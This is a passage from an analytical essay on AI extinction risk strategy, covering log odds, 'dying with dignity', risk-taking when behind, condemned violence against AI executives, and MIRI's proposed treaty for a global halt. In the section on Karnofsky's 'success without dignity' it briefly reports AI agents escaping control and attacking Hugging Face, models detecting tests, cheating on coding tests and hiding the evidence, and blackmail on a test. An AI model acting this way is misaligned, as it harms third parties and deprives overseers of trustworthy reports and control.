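Another commenter compared the problem to picking a combination lock in the dark, without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 rules out nine-tenths of the combinations, which is 3.32 bits of progress. That leaves 6.64 bits if the lock has three dials and nearly 30 if it has ten. People who disagree about the number of dials can still agree on how much they have learned. But learning that digit raises the chance that the next guess opens the lock from 0.1% to 1% if there are three dials, and only from one in ten billion to one in a billion if there are ten.

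Bits are a good unit for comparing safety projects whose effects are known. Comparing safety work with bed nets, or with time at home, requires converting the bits back into percentage points, and that conversion depends on p(doom). In Christiano's example, the same breakthrough saves ten times as many lives in expectation on his figures as on Yudkowsky's. The two men could agree on every project's score in bits and still reasonably disagree about whether to spend a career on any of them.

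They would also have to agree on what counts as progress, and often they don't. In another commenter's version, a plane has crashed in the sea and the survivors know that the shore is to the west but not how far. The optimist and the pessimist can agree on how far they have swum. In AI safety, though, people dispute the direction as well as the distance. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky said that almost everyone in the field was doing work that would predictably be useless against a superintelligence. He expected research into the inner workings of models to turn up interesting patterns, when people needed to know whether the AI was plotting to kill them. Someone who shares that view might give a project zero bits where Christiano would give it one. Measuring progress in bits removes the part of a disagreement that comes from different starting points, but for many projects that may be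 the smaller part.

### Why log odds are the wrong thing to maximize

Soon after the essay appeared, a commenter pointed out that anyone who tried to maximize expected log odds would make incoherent choices. Suppose one policy gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, and another gives a 1% chance if a coin lands heads and a 0.1% chance if it lands tails. The second policy has a higher overall chance of survival, 0.55%, but lower expected log odds, so someone maximizing expected log odds would choose the first.

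| Policy | Overall chance of survival | Log odds of the overall chance | Average log odds after the coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% for certain | 0.50% | −7.64 bits | −7.64 bits |
| Even chance of 0.1% or 1% | 0.55% | −7.50 bits | −8.30 bits |

Whether the coin-flip policy wins depends on whether one takes the logarithm before or after averaging. In practice, that order depends on when somebody looks at the coin. Looking doesn't change humanity's chances, so it shouldn't change which policy is better.

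John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions must act as if they were maximizing the average value of the final outcomes. Here the only final outcomes are survival and catastrophe, so a consistent person who prefers survival ranks policies only by the overall probability of survival.

Maximizing average log odds would also give people a reason to avoid information. Suppose someone has chosen the coin-flip policy and can find out how the coin landed just by looking. Before looking, their log odds are −7.50 bits. After looking, their log odds will average −8.30 bits, so they would rather not know, even if knowing would help them decide what to do next.

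The problem is extreme for a researcher who is 98% sure the world is hopeless and otherwise sees a 50% chance of survival. The log odds of a zero chance are minus infinity, so this researcher's average log odds are also minus infinity, and no project that helps only in the other 2% of worlds can change that. If they average the chances before taking the log odds, they get −6.6 bits, the same as anyone else who puts the chance of survival at 1%. The problem arises only when someone averages log odds over different possibilities, not when they use log odds to express one overall probability.

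### Whether log odds can still guide the next step

One reader replied that a unit of measurement is not the same as a goal, since people count their wealth in dollars without thinking each dollar is equally valuable. Yudkowsky went further. He agreed that one should try to maximize the probability of survival in the long term, but recommended log odds as a guide to the next move, just as a careful gambler bets a fraction of their bankroll. A gambler who expects many more chances to bet doesn't stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling their money and a 49% chance of going bankrupt.

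The Kelly criterion is a gambler's rule for choosing the stake that maximizes the average logarithm of wealth. For an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning, that stake is 2% of the bankroll. A gambler who stakes everything each time increases their average wealth by 2% per bet, but has only about a 0.1% chance of avoiding bankruptcy over ten bets.

According to *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, the best reasons for following the Kelly rule depend on assuming that the value of money grows as its logarithm, so that each extra dollar is worth less the more one has. Repeated betting is not enough by itself. A gambler who valued every dollar equally would maximize expected value by staking everything each time, however many bets were to come. Each percentage point of survival probability is likewise worth as much as the last, so the Kelly rule is not a good argument for thinking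 about survival in logarithms.

Yudkowsky's reply might still hold given another condition he mentioned, that gains eventually bring diminishing returns. On the logistic curve, returns diminish once the chance of survival passes 50%. Suppose the chance is 1%, and a researcher must choose between a steady project that is certain to double the odds and a risky one that is equally likely to multiply them by five or halve them.

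| Project | Average bits gained | Survival if no more progress follows | Survival if six more bits follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.00 | 2.0% | 56.4% |
| Risky | 0.66 | 2.7% | 50.4% |

The steady project adds more bits, but the risky one raises the chance of survival more if no one makes further progress. If other people later add six bits, the steady project is better on both measures. Log odds are a good guide here only for someone who expects a lot of further progress.

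But a person who is sure that six more bits are coming should already put the chance of survival at 39%. A commenter argued more generally that anyone who expects to gain log odds should raise their estimate now. Yudkowsky's defence therefore fails for a pessimist who sees a 1% chance of survival in every plausible world, after allowing for everything other people will do. Counting bits would make this pessimist too cautious. A project with a one-in-ten chance of adding seven bits adds only 0.7 bits on average, less than a project that adds one bit for certain, yet it raises the chance of survival by an average of 5.5 percentage points instead of one.

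The defence is much stronger for the researcher who thinks 98% of worlds are hopeless and the other 2% are coin flips. In the coin-flip worlds, the steady project adds 16.7 percentage points and the risky one adds 8.3. Yudkowsky's view is closer to this researcher's, since he thinks humanity survives only if something surprising happens and people are ready for it. So he can reasonably use average bits as a rule of thumb, provided he counts them in the worlds where the surprise happens. Other people with the same p(doom) may not have this reason to use average bits.

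### The complaint that it amounts to giving up

Most of the argument after the essay was about mood. A pseudonymous reader, AI_WAIFU, wrote a much-admired reply saying that helping humanity to die with dignity was emotionally "tantamount to giving up", whatever the odds. AI_WAIFU expected to fight much less hard for dignity than for a future worth living in, and did not want to remember having aimed so low if the world survived.

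Bensinger liked both the essay and the reply. He thought the essay helped keep people from losing touch with reality and the reply helped keep them from losing motivation. He thought people should try both attitudes and keep whichever worked for them.

Ladish, who works on AI risk, proposed "playing to your outs" as a replacement. In card games, an "out" is a card that would let a losing player win. A Magic: The Gathering player who is far enough behind will almost always lose by trying to limit the damage. It is better for the player to work out which draws could still win the game and prepare to use them. Ladish credited the idea to a conversation with Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix.

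Ladish considered this the same strategy as Yudkowsky's and objected only to the name. An internet search for "dying with dignity" brought up terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives, which suggested to him someone who had peacefully stopped fighting. A Magic player in a bad position, by contrast, knows they will probably lose but stays alert until the game is over. Ladish thought people could be hopeful and still be honest about the odds, and said that imagining a glorious future helped him get up in the morning.

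Ladish also warned that the comparison is imperfect. A Magic player knows what is in the deck, but people working on AI have to find a real out before they can play to it, and may spend most of their time looking. In the discussion under his post, he said that he didn't currently know of any outs and was working on things that an out might need.

Several readers thought this difference from Magic was serious enough to justify rejecting the slogan. People who act as though the outs they can think of are the only ones may ruin others they never noticed. One of the outs may be that the position is less bad than it looks, in which case ordinary sensible play is better than a desperate attempt to win. Another reader expected that a hundred people each playing to their own outs would often work against one another. The dignity framing makes these mistakes less tempting because it does not tell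 people to look for a winning move.

The slogans may suit different moments. One reader found a period of mourning and acceptance important, mostly in 2017, but did not think mourning was the right mood for daily tasks. Others may need no slogan. *On expected utility, part 2* defends choices that will predictably fail. Its argument, like Wilkinson's for fanaticism, moves step by step from a certain rescue to a long shot. A person who can accept such a choice and act on it without losing heart has changed their psychology and can keep survival as the goal.

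### Whether gloom makes people work less

The essay seems to have motivated some commenters and discouraged others. One reader said it had finally persuaded them to try to solve alignment, and set aside four days to start. Another decided to reorient their life. A third, who could not face the prospect without feeling terrible, said they were going drinking. Ladish had recently spoken to a leading alignment researcher who had become less motivated because of Yudkowsky's constant predictions that every plan would fail. People who lost interest are unlikely to have commented, so the thread probably understates the discouragement.

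Yudkowsky wrote in the essay that he had fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, had partly burned himself out, and was now trying a little less hard. Easing off makes sense if he was responding to percentage points, since on the logistic curve an hour of work raises the chance of survival by far more points at 50% than near zero. It also suggests that even Yudkowsky, who proposed counting bits, had not fully replaced the original goal with it.

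The best experimental evidence comes from research on climate change. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 short interventions on nearly 60,000 people in 63 countries. One intervention, which presented distressing facts about the consequences of climate change, raised the proportion of people willing to share climate information on social media by about 12 percentage points, more than any other. Participants could also do a more demanding task, searching through pages of numbers, where each completed page paid for a real tree. No intervention made people do more of this work, and several, including the one with distressing facts, made them do less.

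Good news can discourage effort too. *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) found that an optimistic message about progress in cutting carbon emissions left people less motivated to help than a pessimistic one, apparently because it made the danger seem smaller. A later American experiment by Goldwert and colleagues (2025) compared 17 interventions meant to encourage climate advocacy. The most consistently effective told people that acting together works and that it feels good to take part. These studies suggest that people respond best when they believe both that the danger is serious and that they can do something about it.

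These results apply only loosely to AI safety. The participants were mostly members of the public giving a few minutes of their time, while safety researchers have chosen the subject as a career. The gloomy material in the 63-country experiment described how bad climate change would be, but did not include the claim that people's efforts would almost certainly fail. Readers found that part of Yudkowsky's message hardest to bear, and if anything it would probably discourage people more. The tree-planting task is the closest match to research, since both demand tedious effort, and its result counts mildly against gloomy messages. The same experiment is more favourable to gloomy messages in public campaigning, where part of the aim is to get people to pass a message on.

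No survey seems to measure whether AI safety workers with a higher p(doom) work less or leave sooner. The closest is Bensinger's, in which two of the five MIRI researchers put the risk at 96% and 98% and were evidently still at work. Such pessimism therefore doesn't stop everyone from working, but a survey of current staff leaves out anyone who has already quit because of it.

Even if gloom reduces effort, a pessimist may do better by being frank about the odds. Suppose frankness makes a field do 10% less work, and the odds of survival are proportional to the useful work done. The field then loses about 0.15 bits, and a 1% chance of survival falls to 0.9%. It recovers the loss if accurate beliefs lead people to choose projects that are about 11% more useful per hour. Yudkowsky thinks most of the field is working on the wrong things, so from his point of view an 11% improvement would be easy.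 Someone who thinks the field's priorities are already about right has less to gain from frankness and should worry more about morale.

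## Assuming a favourable world, and gambling when behind

Someone who openly gives humanity a 1% chance of survival may still want to ignore that estimate when choosing a plan. For example, a researcher may have a safety technique that will work only if advanced AI systems turn out to be easy to supervise. The researcher thinks this is unlikely, but reasons that if the systems are hard to supervise, everyone will die whatever the researcher does, so nothing is lost by acting as if they will be easy to supervise.

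Yudkowsky argued against this in his 2022 essay on dying with dignity. He expected people who make one such assumption to keep making more. The researcher learns that there may be too little time to test the technique, and assumes there will be enough, because otherwise all is lost. Then a rival company looks likely to ignore the technique, and the researcher assumes it won't. Five independent assumptions with a 30% chance each have a 0.24% chance of all being true, so someone who makes all five is planning for about one world in 400. Yudkowsky wrote that even a good argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption would work only once, and that people who think this way seldom keep count.

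The 0.24% figure assumes that the five assumptions are independent. They might instead all depend on whether the whole problem is easy. If there is a 25% chance that it is, and each assumption is 90% likely in that case and 10% likely otherwise, each still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is about 15%. The researcher's own assumptions, about the technology, the time available and a rival's conduct, look mostly independent, so 0.24% is the closer estimate for them.

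Yudkowsky also thought the worlds where humanity survives rarely contain the particular miracle someone chose in advance. He thought people in those worlds keep working on the problem as it really looks until something unforeseen makes it easier. He warned that surprises more often make things harder. When engineers misunderstand a rocket, it usually explodes early rather than flying perfectly on half the fuel.

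His last objection was that such plans do harm, because people who answer every criticism with "if not, we're doomed anyway" can't notice that their plan is bad, and because the plan takes money and staff from work that would help under many different surprises. He also discounted heavily for optimism, writing that a scheme that seems 40% likely to work in an untested field like this one has no chance in practice. Taken literally, that is too strong, but some discount is reasonable, because someone who picks the most promising of twenty schemes will probably pick one they have overrated.

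### Where this conflicts with aiming at middling worlds

The advice to aim at middling worlds, where effort changes the outcome most, also has pessimists planning for a world they consider unlikely. Yudkowsky's objections apply to some versions of it and not others. If a plan relies on an assumption A, its expected effect on survival is

P(A) × (gain if A is true) + (1 − P(A)) × (gain if A is false).

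Following the advice properly means counting both parts, but someone who acts as if A is true sets P(A) to 1, which removes the second part. This does no harm when they compare two plans that have effects only if A is true, since P(A) scales both equally. It misleads them when a plan does harm in the worlds where A is false. If A is 2% likely and the plan raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points when A is true, the expected gain is 0.4 points. If survival is 1% likely when A is false, and the plan halves that chance by using up scarce researchers, the expected loss is 0.49 points. The plan lowers the overall chance of survival by 0.09 points, but a researcher who assumes A would count it as a gain of 20 points.

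That loss can't happen if survival is impossible whenever A is false. A researcher who thinks 98% of worlds are hopeless can therefore plan entirely for the other 2%. This is a mistake only if survival is possible in some of the 98%.

The disagreement is therefore about which worlds hold most of humanity's remaining chance of survival. Suppose a specialised plan would double the chance of survival in worlds where assumption A is true and do nothing elsewhere, while more general preparation would raise the chance by a fifth in every world. The specialised plan is better only if A is true in more than a fifth of the worlds where humanity survives. An unlikely assumption can still pass this test. Yudkowsky expects most people's favourite assumptions to fail it, and he is probably right about narrow ones, such as that one particular technique will work on a superintelligence. But a broad assumption,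 such as that alignment is ordinary hard engineering, could easily be true in most of the worlds where humanity survives.

### Steps that any success needs

Ladish, who proposed "playing to your outs", distinguished between "comfortable improbabilities" and things that have to work for humanity to avoid extinction. He expected any successful plan to need several things to go right, and thought it legitimate to work on one of them even if the others will probably fail. If the steps are independent, doubling one step's chance of working doubles the whole plan's chance, and the person working on that step doesn't have to pretend that the others will work.

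However, few steps are necessary for every kind of success. A way to read an AI's intentions looks essential to anyone who expects humanity to build a superintelligence, but humanity could survive without it if no one ever built a superintelligence.

Some of Ladish's readers doubted that people know what their outs are. One gave the example of someone who is convinced that only a delay can save humanity and so may consider a drastic plan to cause one. The plan looks rational if nobody on Earth has found, or will find, a better approach. People rarely state that assumption, because they make it by not asking whether a better approach exists. The same reader argued that a plan that does huge damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem, so a slogan that inspires many good plans and a few terrible ones could do harm on balance. Ladish called this a legitimate concern, but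 said that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. This is limited comfort, since the cult's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

### Whether survival needs exceptional competence

Yudkowsky thinks humanity needs both a lucky surprise and the competence to use it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Coefficient Giving, argued in 2023 that luck might be enough, a possibility he called "success without dignity". He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the fields that work on AI risk essentially didn't grow and research produced no highly surprising insights.

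In his account, companies first build AI systems of roughly human ability. These might be safe with fairly simple precautions, such as training some AIs to point out dangers in others, or searching hard for situations in which a model misbehaves. Safe systems could then do far more safety research than people can, and would outnumber the dangerous ones. They might find a cheap method of alignment, demonstrate the danger clearly enough to persuade governments to act, or make computer systems so secure that even a very capable AI could not break out. Karnofsky accepted that AI might instead pass human ability too quickly for any of this to happen, but put the chance of that below 50%.

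He also argued that success usually comes despite a great deal of incompetence. He thinks this was true of smallpox eradication, cheap solar power and the decades without nuclear war, and he expects the same incompetence with AI. That incompetence won't necessarily lead to catastrophe, just as a person sleeping under a bed net with holes in it won't necessarily get malaria.

Most of Karnofsky's examples allowed people to fail and try again. A vaccination campaign that went badly in one district could be repeated the next year, whereas Yudkowsky expects no second attempt with a superintelligence. Both men cite nuclear weapons, the closest parallel. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) credits the hard work of people who built an international system against proliferation, with the help of two superpowers that hated each other. Karnofsky treats the same decades as a case of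 muddling through, and the history fits either reading.

By late 2026, Karnofsky's prediction of a mess looks right. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before they attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). As Karnofsky guessed, companies have also come to rely more on rewarding models for results, which he thought riskier than supervising each step. His hope that models of about human ability would find it too hard to fool their supervisors looks weaker. Yudkowsky notes that the latest models usually know when someone is testing them, and that some have cheated on coding tests and then cleaned up the evidence. But Anthropic trained away blackmail on one test, which is the kind of easy fix Karnofsky had in mind.

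His main claim, that a mess needn't end in catastrophe, is still untested. Yudkowsky also expects humanity to survive its mistakes until somebody builds a superintelligence, so the absence of takeover deaths so far isn't evidence for either view over the other.

### Taking risks when behind

A losing side can gain by taking more risk. An ice hockey team one goal down in the last minute often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. It will probably concede another goal, but losing by two is no worse than losing by one.

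A team whose final margin follows a bell curve centred two points below what it needs, with a standard deviation of one point, wins 2.3% of the time. A riskier style that doubles the standard deviation raises this to 15.9%, or to 10.6% if it also lowers the average margin by half a point. If the curve is instead centred two points above what the team needs, doubling the standard deviation cuts the chance of winning from 97.7% to 84.1%.

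Extinction is similar, because narrowly failing to prevent it is as bad as failing badly. Someone who puts the chance of survival at 2% has only two percentage points to lose. They might accept a gamble with a 10% chance of raising survival to 30% and a 90% chance of reducing it to zero, since the average result is 3%, a gain of one point.

But the person could be wrong about the 2%. If the chance of survival is really 40%, and a successful gamble would raise it only to 60%, then gambling gives an average chance of 6%, which is 34 points lower than not gambling.

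| Situation | Survival without the gamble | Survival with the gamble | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pessimist is right | 2% | 3% | +1 point |
| The pessimist is wrong | 40% | 6% | −34 points |
| One-in-ten chance that the pessimist is wrong | 5.8% | 3.3% | −2.5 points |

If the chance of this mistake is one in ten, the gamble loses 2.5 points overall. It breaks even at one in 35, so the pessimist would have to be more than 97% sure that things are as bad as they look. Few people can justify that much confidence in their own p(doom), because informed estimates differ so widely.

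The gamble can do harm only because failure lowers the chance of survival. If failure left that chance unchanged, the same gamble would raise a 2% chance by 2.8 percentage points and a 40% chance by two, so pessimists and optimists should both accept it. Research on an unlikely idea is usually close to this, because it mainly takes up the researchers' time. A rush to build an aligned superintelligence before anyone else is much more like the original gamble, because failure destroys whatever chance everyone else had.

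### Acting alone

A ruinous gamble is more likely to be taken when many people can take it. Suppose twenty people could each take a gamble that would do harm, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 64%. With a hundred people, it is over 99%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

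The people who take a drastic step will tend to be those who made the largest errors in judging it. In AI safety, these are likely to be the most pessimistic people, because the gamble looks best to someone who thinks there is almost nothing to lose. Someone considering such a step should ask who else could have taken it, and treat their decision not to take it as evidence against it. This matters much less for projects that do no harm if they fail, since it is usually good to have twenty people try those independently.

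### Lying, lawbreaking and violence

Yudkowsky's essay rejects unethical schemes for saving the world partly because of their consequences. He discusses a plan to rob a bank and give the money to the poor. Someone who thinks consequentialism recommends this has counted the money but left out other consequences, such as the chance of getting caught, the harm to the reputation of the robber's cause, and what happens to a society where people can't safely keep savings. Yudkowsky advises people who don't naturally notice these consequences to stop reasoning with expected utilities and trust their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

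Lying about the odds has hidden harms of the same kind. If good people lie whenever the stakes are high, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can't coordinate even with one another. The harm is greatest in worlds where humanity still has a chance, because if an unexpected hope appears, people who have spent years deceiving the public to keep it calm will need the public to believe them.

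*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that private violence can't prevent an AI catastrophe. A company would replace a chief executive who disappeared, its researchers would move to other firms, and its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed. Stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the people. Only a worldwide ban could help, and only governments can enforce one. Yudkowsky accepts that this means force, including an airstrike on an illegal data centre as a last resort, but he wants force that everyone can foresee and avoid by obeying the law. He compares private violence to a parent killing puppies because their child has cancer, which wouldn't cure the cancer however desperate the parent was.

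A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* thought this comparison missed how an attacker thinks. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, but the head of an AI company has some influence on AI, so an attacker may believe that removing him gains time. The commenter considered this a very poor model of the world but wanted people to understand it so they could dissuade potential attackers. That seems right, because even a short delay could have some value to a pessimist, so the case against violence can't rest only on the claim that it achieves nothing. Violence also frightens the voters and politicians whose agreement a ban would need, and it discredits everyone else who warns of extinction. An attacker who is wrong about how hopeless things are could hurt humanity's chances far more than they could have helped them.

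Arguments like these condemn violence only if it would fail. Yudkowsky described himself as relatively safe to be around because he would do nothing extreme and unethical unless it would really save the world, and he is sure that no such act would. Some people will find that less reassuring than a plain refusal. The campaign group PauseAI plainly rejects violence in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, saying that attacks are contrary to its aims but, "more to the point", morally wrong.

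Peaceful lawbreaking is a harder case. Yudkowsky cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones, but many nonviolent movements broke the law openly and accepted the punishment. Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and planned to argue in court that an emergency justified the blockade. In August 2026 one of its organisers, 69-year-old Wynd Kaufmyn, became the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026). *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, reported that the jury did not accept fear of superintelligence as a justification and that she was sentenced to 14 days in jail.

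### Threats and attacks in 2025 and 2026

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. They allege that after the attack he went to OpenAI's headquarters, threatened to burn it down, and was carrying a document that called for the killing of AI executives (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). He had written about "our impending extinction", according to court papers quoted in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer blamed a mental health crisis (Associated Press, 2026), and in July she told reporters that he had been suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco,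 *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

Five months before the attack, OpenAI had told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of a reported threat. WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* linked the threat to a man who had belonged to Stop AI. The group then announced that it had expelled a co-founder, Sam Kirchner, after he made statements renouncing nonviolence and assaulted a member who refused him access to funds. It had also warned the police and the major AI companies. City Journal said it was unclear whether Kirchner was the man reported near OpenAI's offices. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported that he was still missing in April 2026.

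Campaign groups immediately condemned the attack on Altman's home. The Future of Life Institute called it "utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI acknowledged in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on its public forum over about two years. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message, and he had no role in the group. Stop AI recalled that he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after being firmly told it would.

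People disagree about how much the talk of doom contributed. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young people even if it never calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against treating groups that want regulation or a pause as violent extremists. Experts interviewed for *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) thought the industry's own talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can also make people desperate.

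Two cases can't settle this, particularly when one defendant may have been psychotic and the other man's intentions are unknown. Belief in doom may still have influenced their choice of targets. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, TheZvi writes that nearly all prominent people who fear extinction have condemned violence for years, but he expects it to become harder to describe the danger honestly without encouraging attacks. PauseAI argues that peaceful campaigns make attacks less likely, because frightened people who find no lawful way to act may act alone. That is plausible, though both men had spent time in such groups or on their forums.

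## Pauses and treaties as long shots

The main lawful cause for someone who fears extinction to join is the campaign for a halt, a stop to the development of more capable AI enforced by treaty or law, called a pause if it is temporary. Many of the most pessimistic people in AI safety now put most of their effort into this campaign. They don't expect it to succeed, but they think researchers are even less likely to solve alignment in time. If nobody builds a superintelligence, it can't kill anyone, however hard alignment is. Governments have also restrained dangerous technologies before, so a halt has some precedent, unlike aligning a superintelligence.

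### What a halt is worth

Let h be the chance that governments impose a halt in time, a the survival probability if they do, and b the survival probability if they don't. Then

survival probability = h·a + (1 − h)·b.

Each percentage point added to h, the chance of a halt, changes the chance of survival by a hundredth of the gap between a, the chance of survival with a halt, and b, the chance without one. If a is 50% and b is 2%, each point of h adds 0.48 points to the chance of survival, or about 38 million lives in expectation. If a is 80% and b is 60%, it adds 0.2 points, so an optimist can favor a halt too. But a halt could also make survival less likely. A badly designed law might stop the careful companies and leave the reckless ones free, so that a is 40% and b is 60%. Each point of h would then lower the chance of survival by 0.2 points.

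The three numbers rest on different kinds of evidence. The chance of a halt, h, is a judgement about politics, while b depends on how hard alignment is and how careful companies would be while racing one another. Someone who sets b at 2% thinks researchers almost certainly won't solve the problem in time, and someone who sets it at 60% thinks something like today's methods will probably be enough.

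The figure for *a* is the hardest to estimate, because a halt has to last and people have to use it well. Suppose they need 20 years, and then have a 75% chance of building superintelligence safely. If the halt breaks down before then, the chance of survival falls back to 2%.

| Chance each year that the halt breaks down | Chance that it lasts 20 years | Survival with a halt (a) | Value of one point of h |
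|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 51% | 0.49 points |
| 5% | 36% | 28% | 0.26 points |
| 10% | 12% | 11% | 0.09 points |

A figure of 50% for a therefore assumes a fairly durable treaty.

A researcher who puts the overall chance of survival at 1% might see a 1% chance of a halt, a 50% chance of survival if it happens and a 0.5% chance if it doesn't. About half of the overall chance of survival then comes from the possibility of a halt. Doubling either the chance of a halt or the chance of survival without one would raise the overall chance to about 1.5%, so the choice between campaigning and technical research depends on which is easier to double.

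### How MIRI came to campaign for a halt

Yudkowsky and two donors founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible, on the theory that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided the theory was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It spent most of the next two decades on technical research. In December 2020, Soares wrote that its latest research push, begun in 2017, had largely failed. MIRI now says on its website that its efforts did not prevent the present emergency and that alignment is not on track to be solved in time.

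MIRI changed strategy in 2023 because it had lost more of its hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had turned out to be more receptive than it expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium was TIME magazine's most-read page for a week, and at a Senate forum that year the majority leader asked the experts present for their p(doom). MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. In terms of the formula, it had lowered its estimate of b and raised its estimate of h, which could justify the change even though h was still small.

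In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less would be enough. Later that year, MIRI noted that its new case was much simpler than its old one. The new case was that superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe if people built it before they were ready, and that they were nowhere near ready. One reader of the original announcement predicted that MIRI would fail in politics and only discourage people from doing technical research. Discouraging that research would be a small loss to someone who shares MIRI's view of b, but a serious one to someone who thinks the research is going well.

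Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers that nobody can interpret, so developers can't choose what goals the finished system will have. They conclude, as MIRI's paper *The Problem* does, that a superintelligence would very likely have the wrong goals and kill everyone. They call on every country to stop, because the result would be the same whoever built it.

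In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) was not persuaded that the book settled the matter. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for Asterisk magazine, objected that today's systems learn from human writing and so take in human values, which earlier versions of MIRI's argument did not have to consider. MIRI staff reply that the book and its online supplement address this. But the case for a halt doesn't need the book's near-certainty. If a is 50%, each percentage point of h adds 0.5 points to the chance of survival when b is zero, and still adds 0.4 points when b is 10%.

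MIRI now has more money for this work. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. It spent about $7 million in 2025. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) describes AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs and privacy in the hope of reaching readers who don't yet worry about extinction. MIRI also published an opinion article asking the US government to lead a global halt. In October 2026, it updated a memo that collects Chinese statements since 2017 in favor of international AI governance.

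### The draft agreement

People have been drafting treaties of this kind for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's governance team wrote a more detailed one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, whose governments would at first be the only members of its executive council.

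The agreement bans training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so companies could not train another model like it, though they could keep using existing ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are advanced AI chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would have to run for roughly two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests a stricter limit of eight chips.

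Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips by checking supply records and power consumption, inspecting sites and listening to whistleblowers. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and, at first, have constant physical access to them. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and their supply chain is concentrated.

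The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable, though its writers admit that such bans are normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, and anyone could train it without breaking the ban. If the trend continued, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the banned research, so governments would interview them and protect whistleblowers. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue.

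Countries that refused to join would face export controls on chips, then sanctions, and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their AI projects. The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it only after alignment researchers had spent years solving problems, among other conditions. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but don't think anyone can count on that to be enough.

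Their plan has a deadline, however. In November 2025 they thought it would work if governments adopted it then, and they wanted a halt before anyone trained an AI that could do much of AI research by itself. After that, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be more intrusive. *Pacing the Frontier*, an employee statement from July 2026, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A treaty signed in 2027 might therefore have to go further than this draft, which would make it harder to agree on and enforce.

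### How likely governments are to agree

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. Public concern has grown a good deal since they wrote, but no government has committed to anything like a halt.

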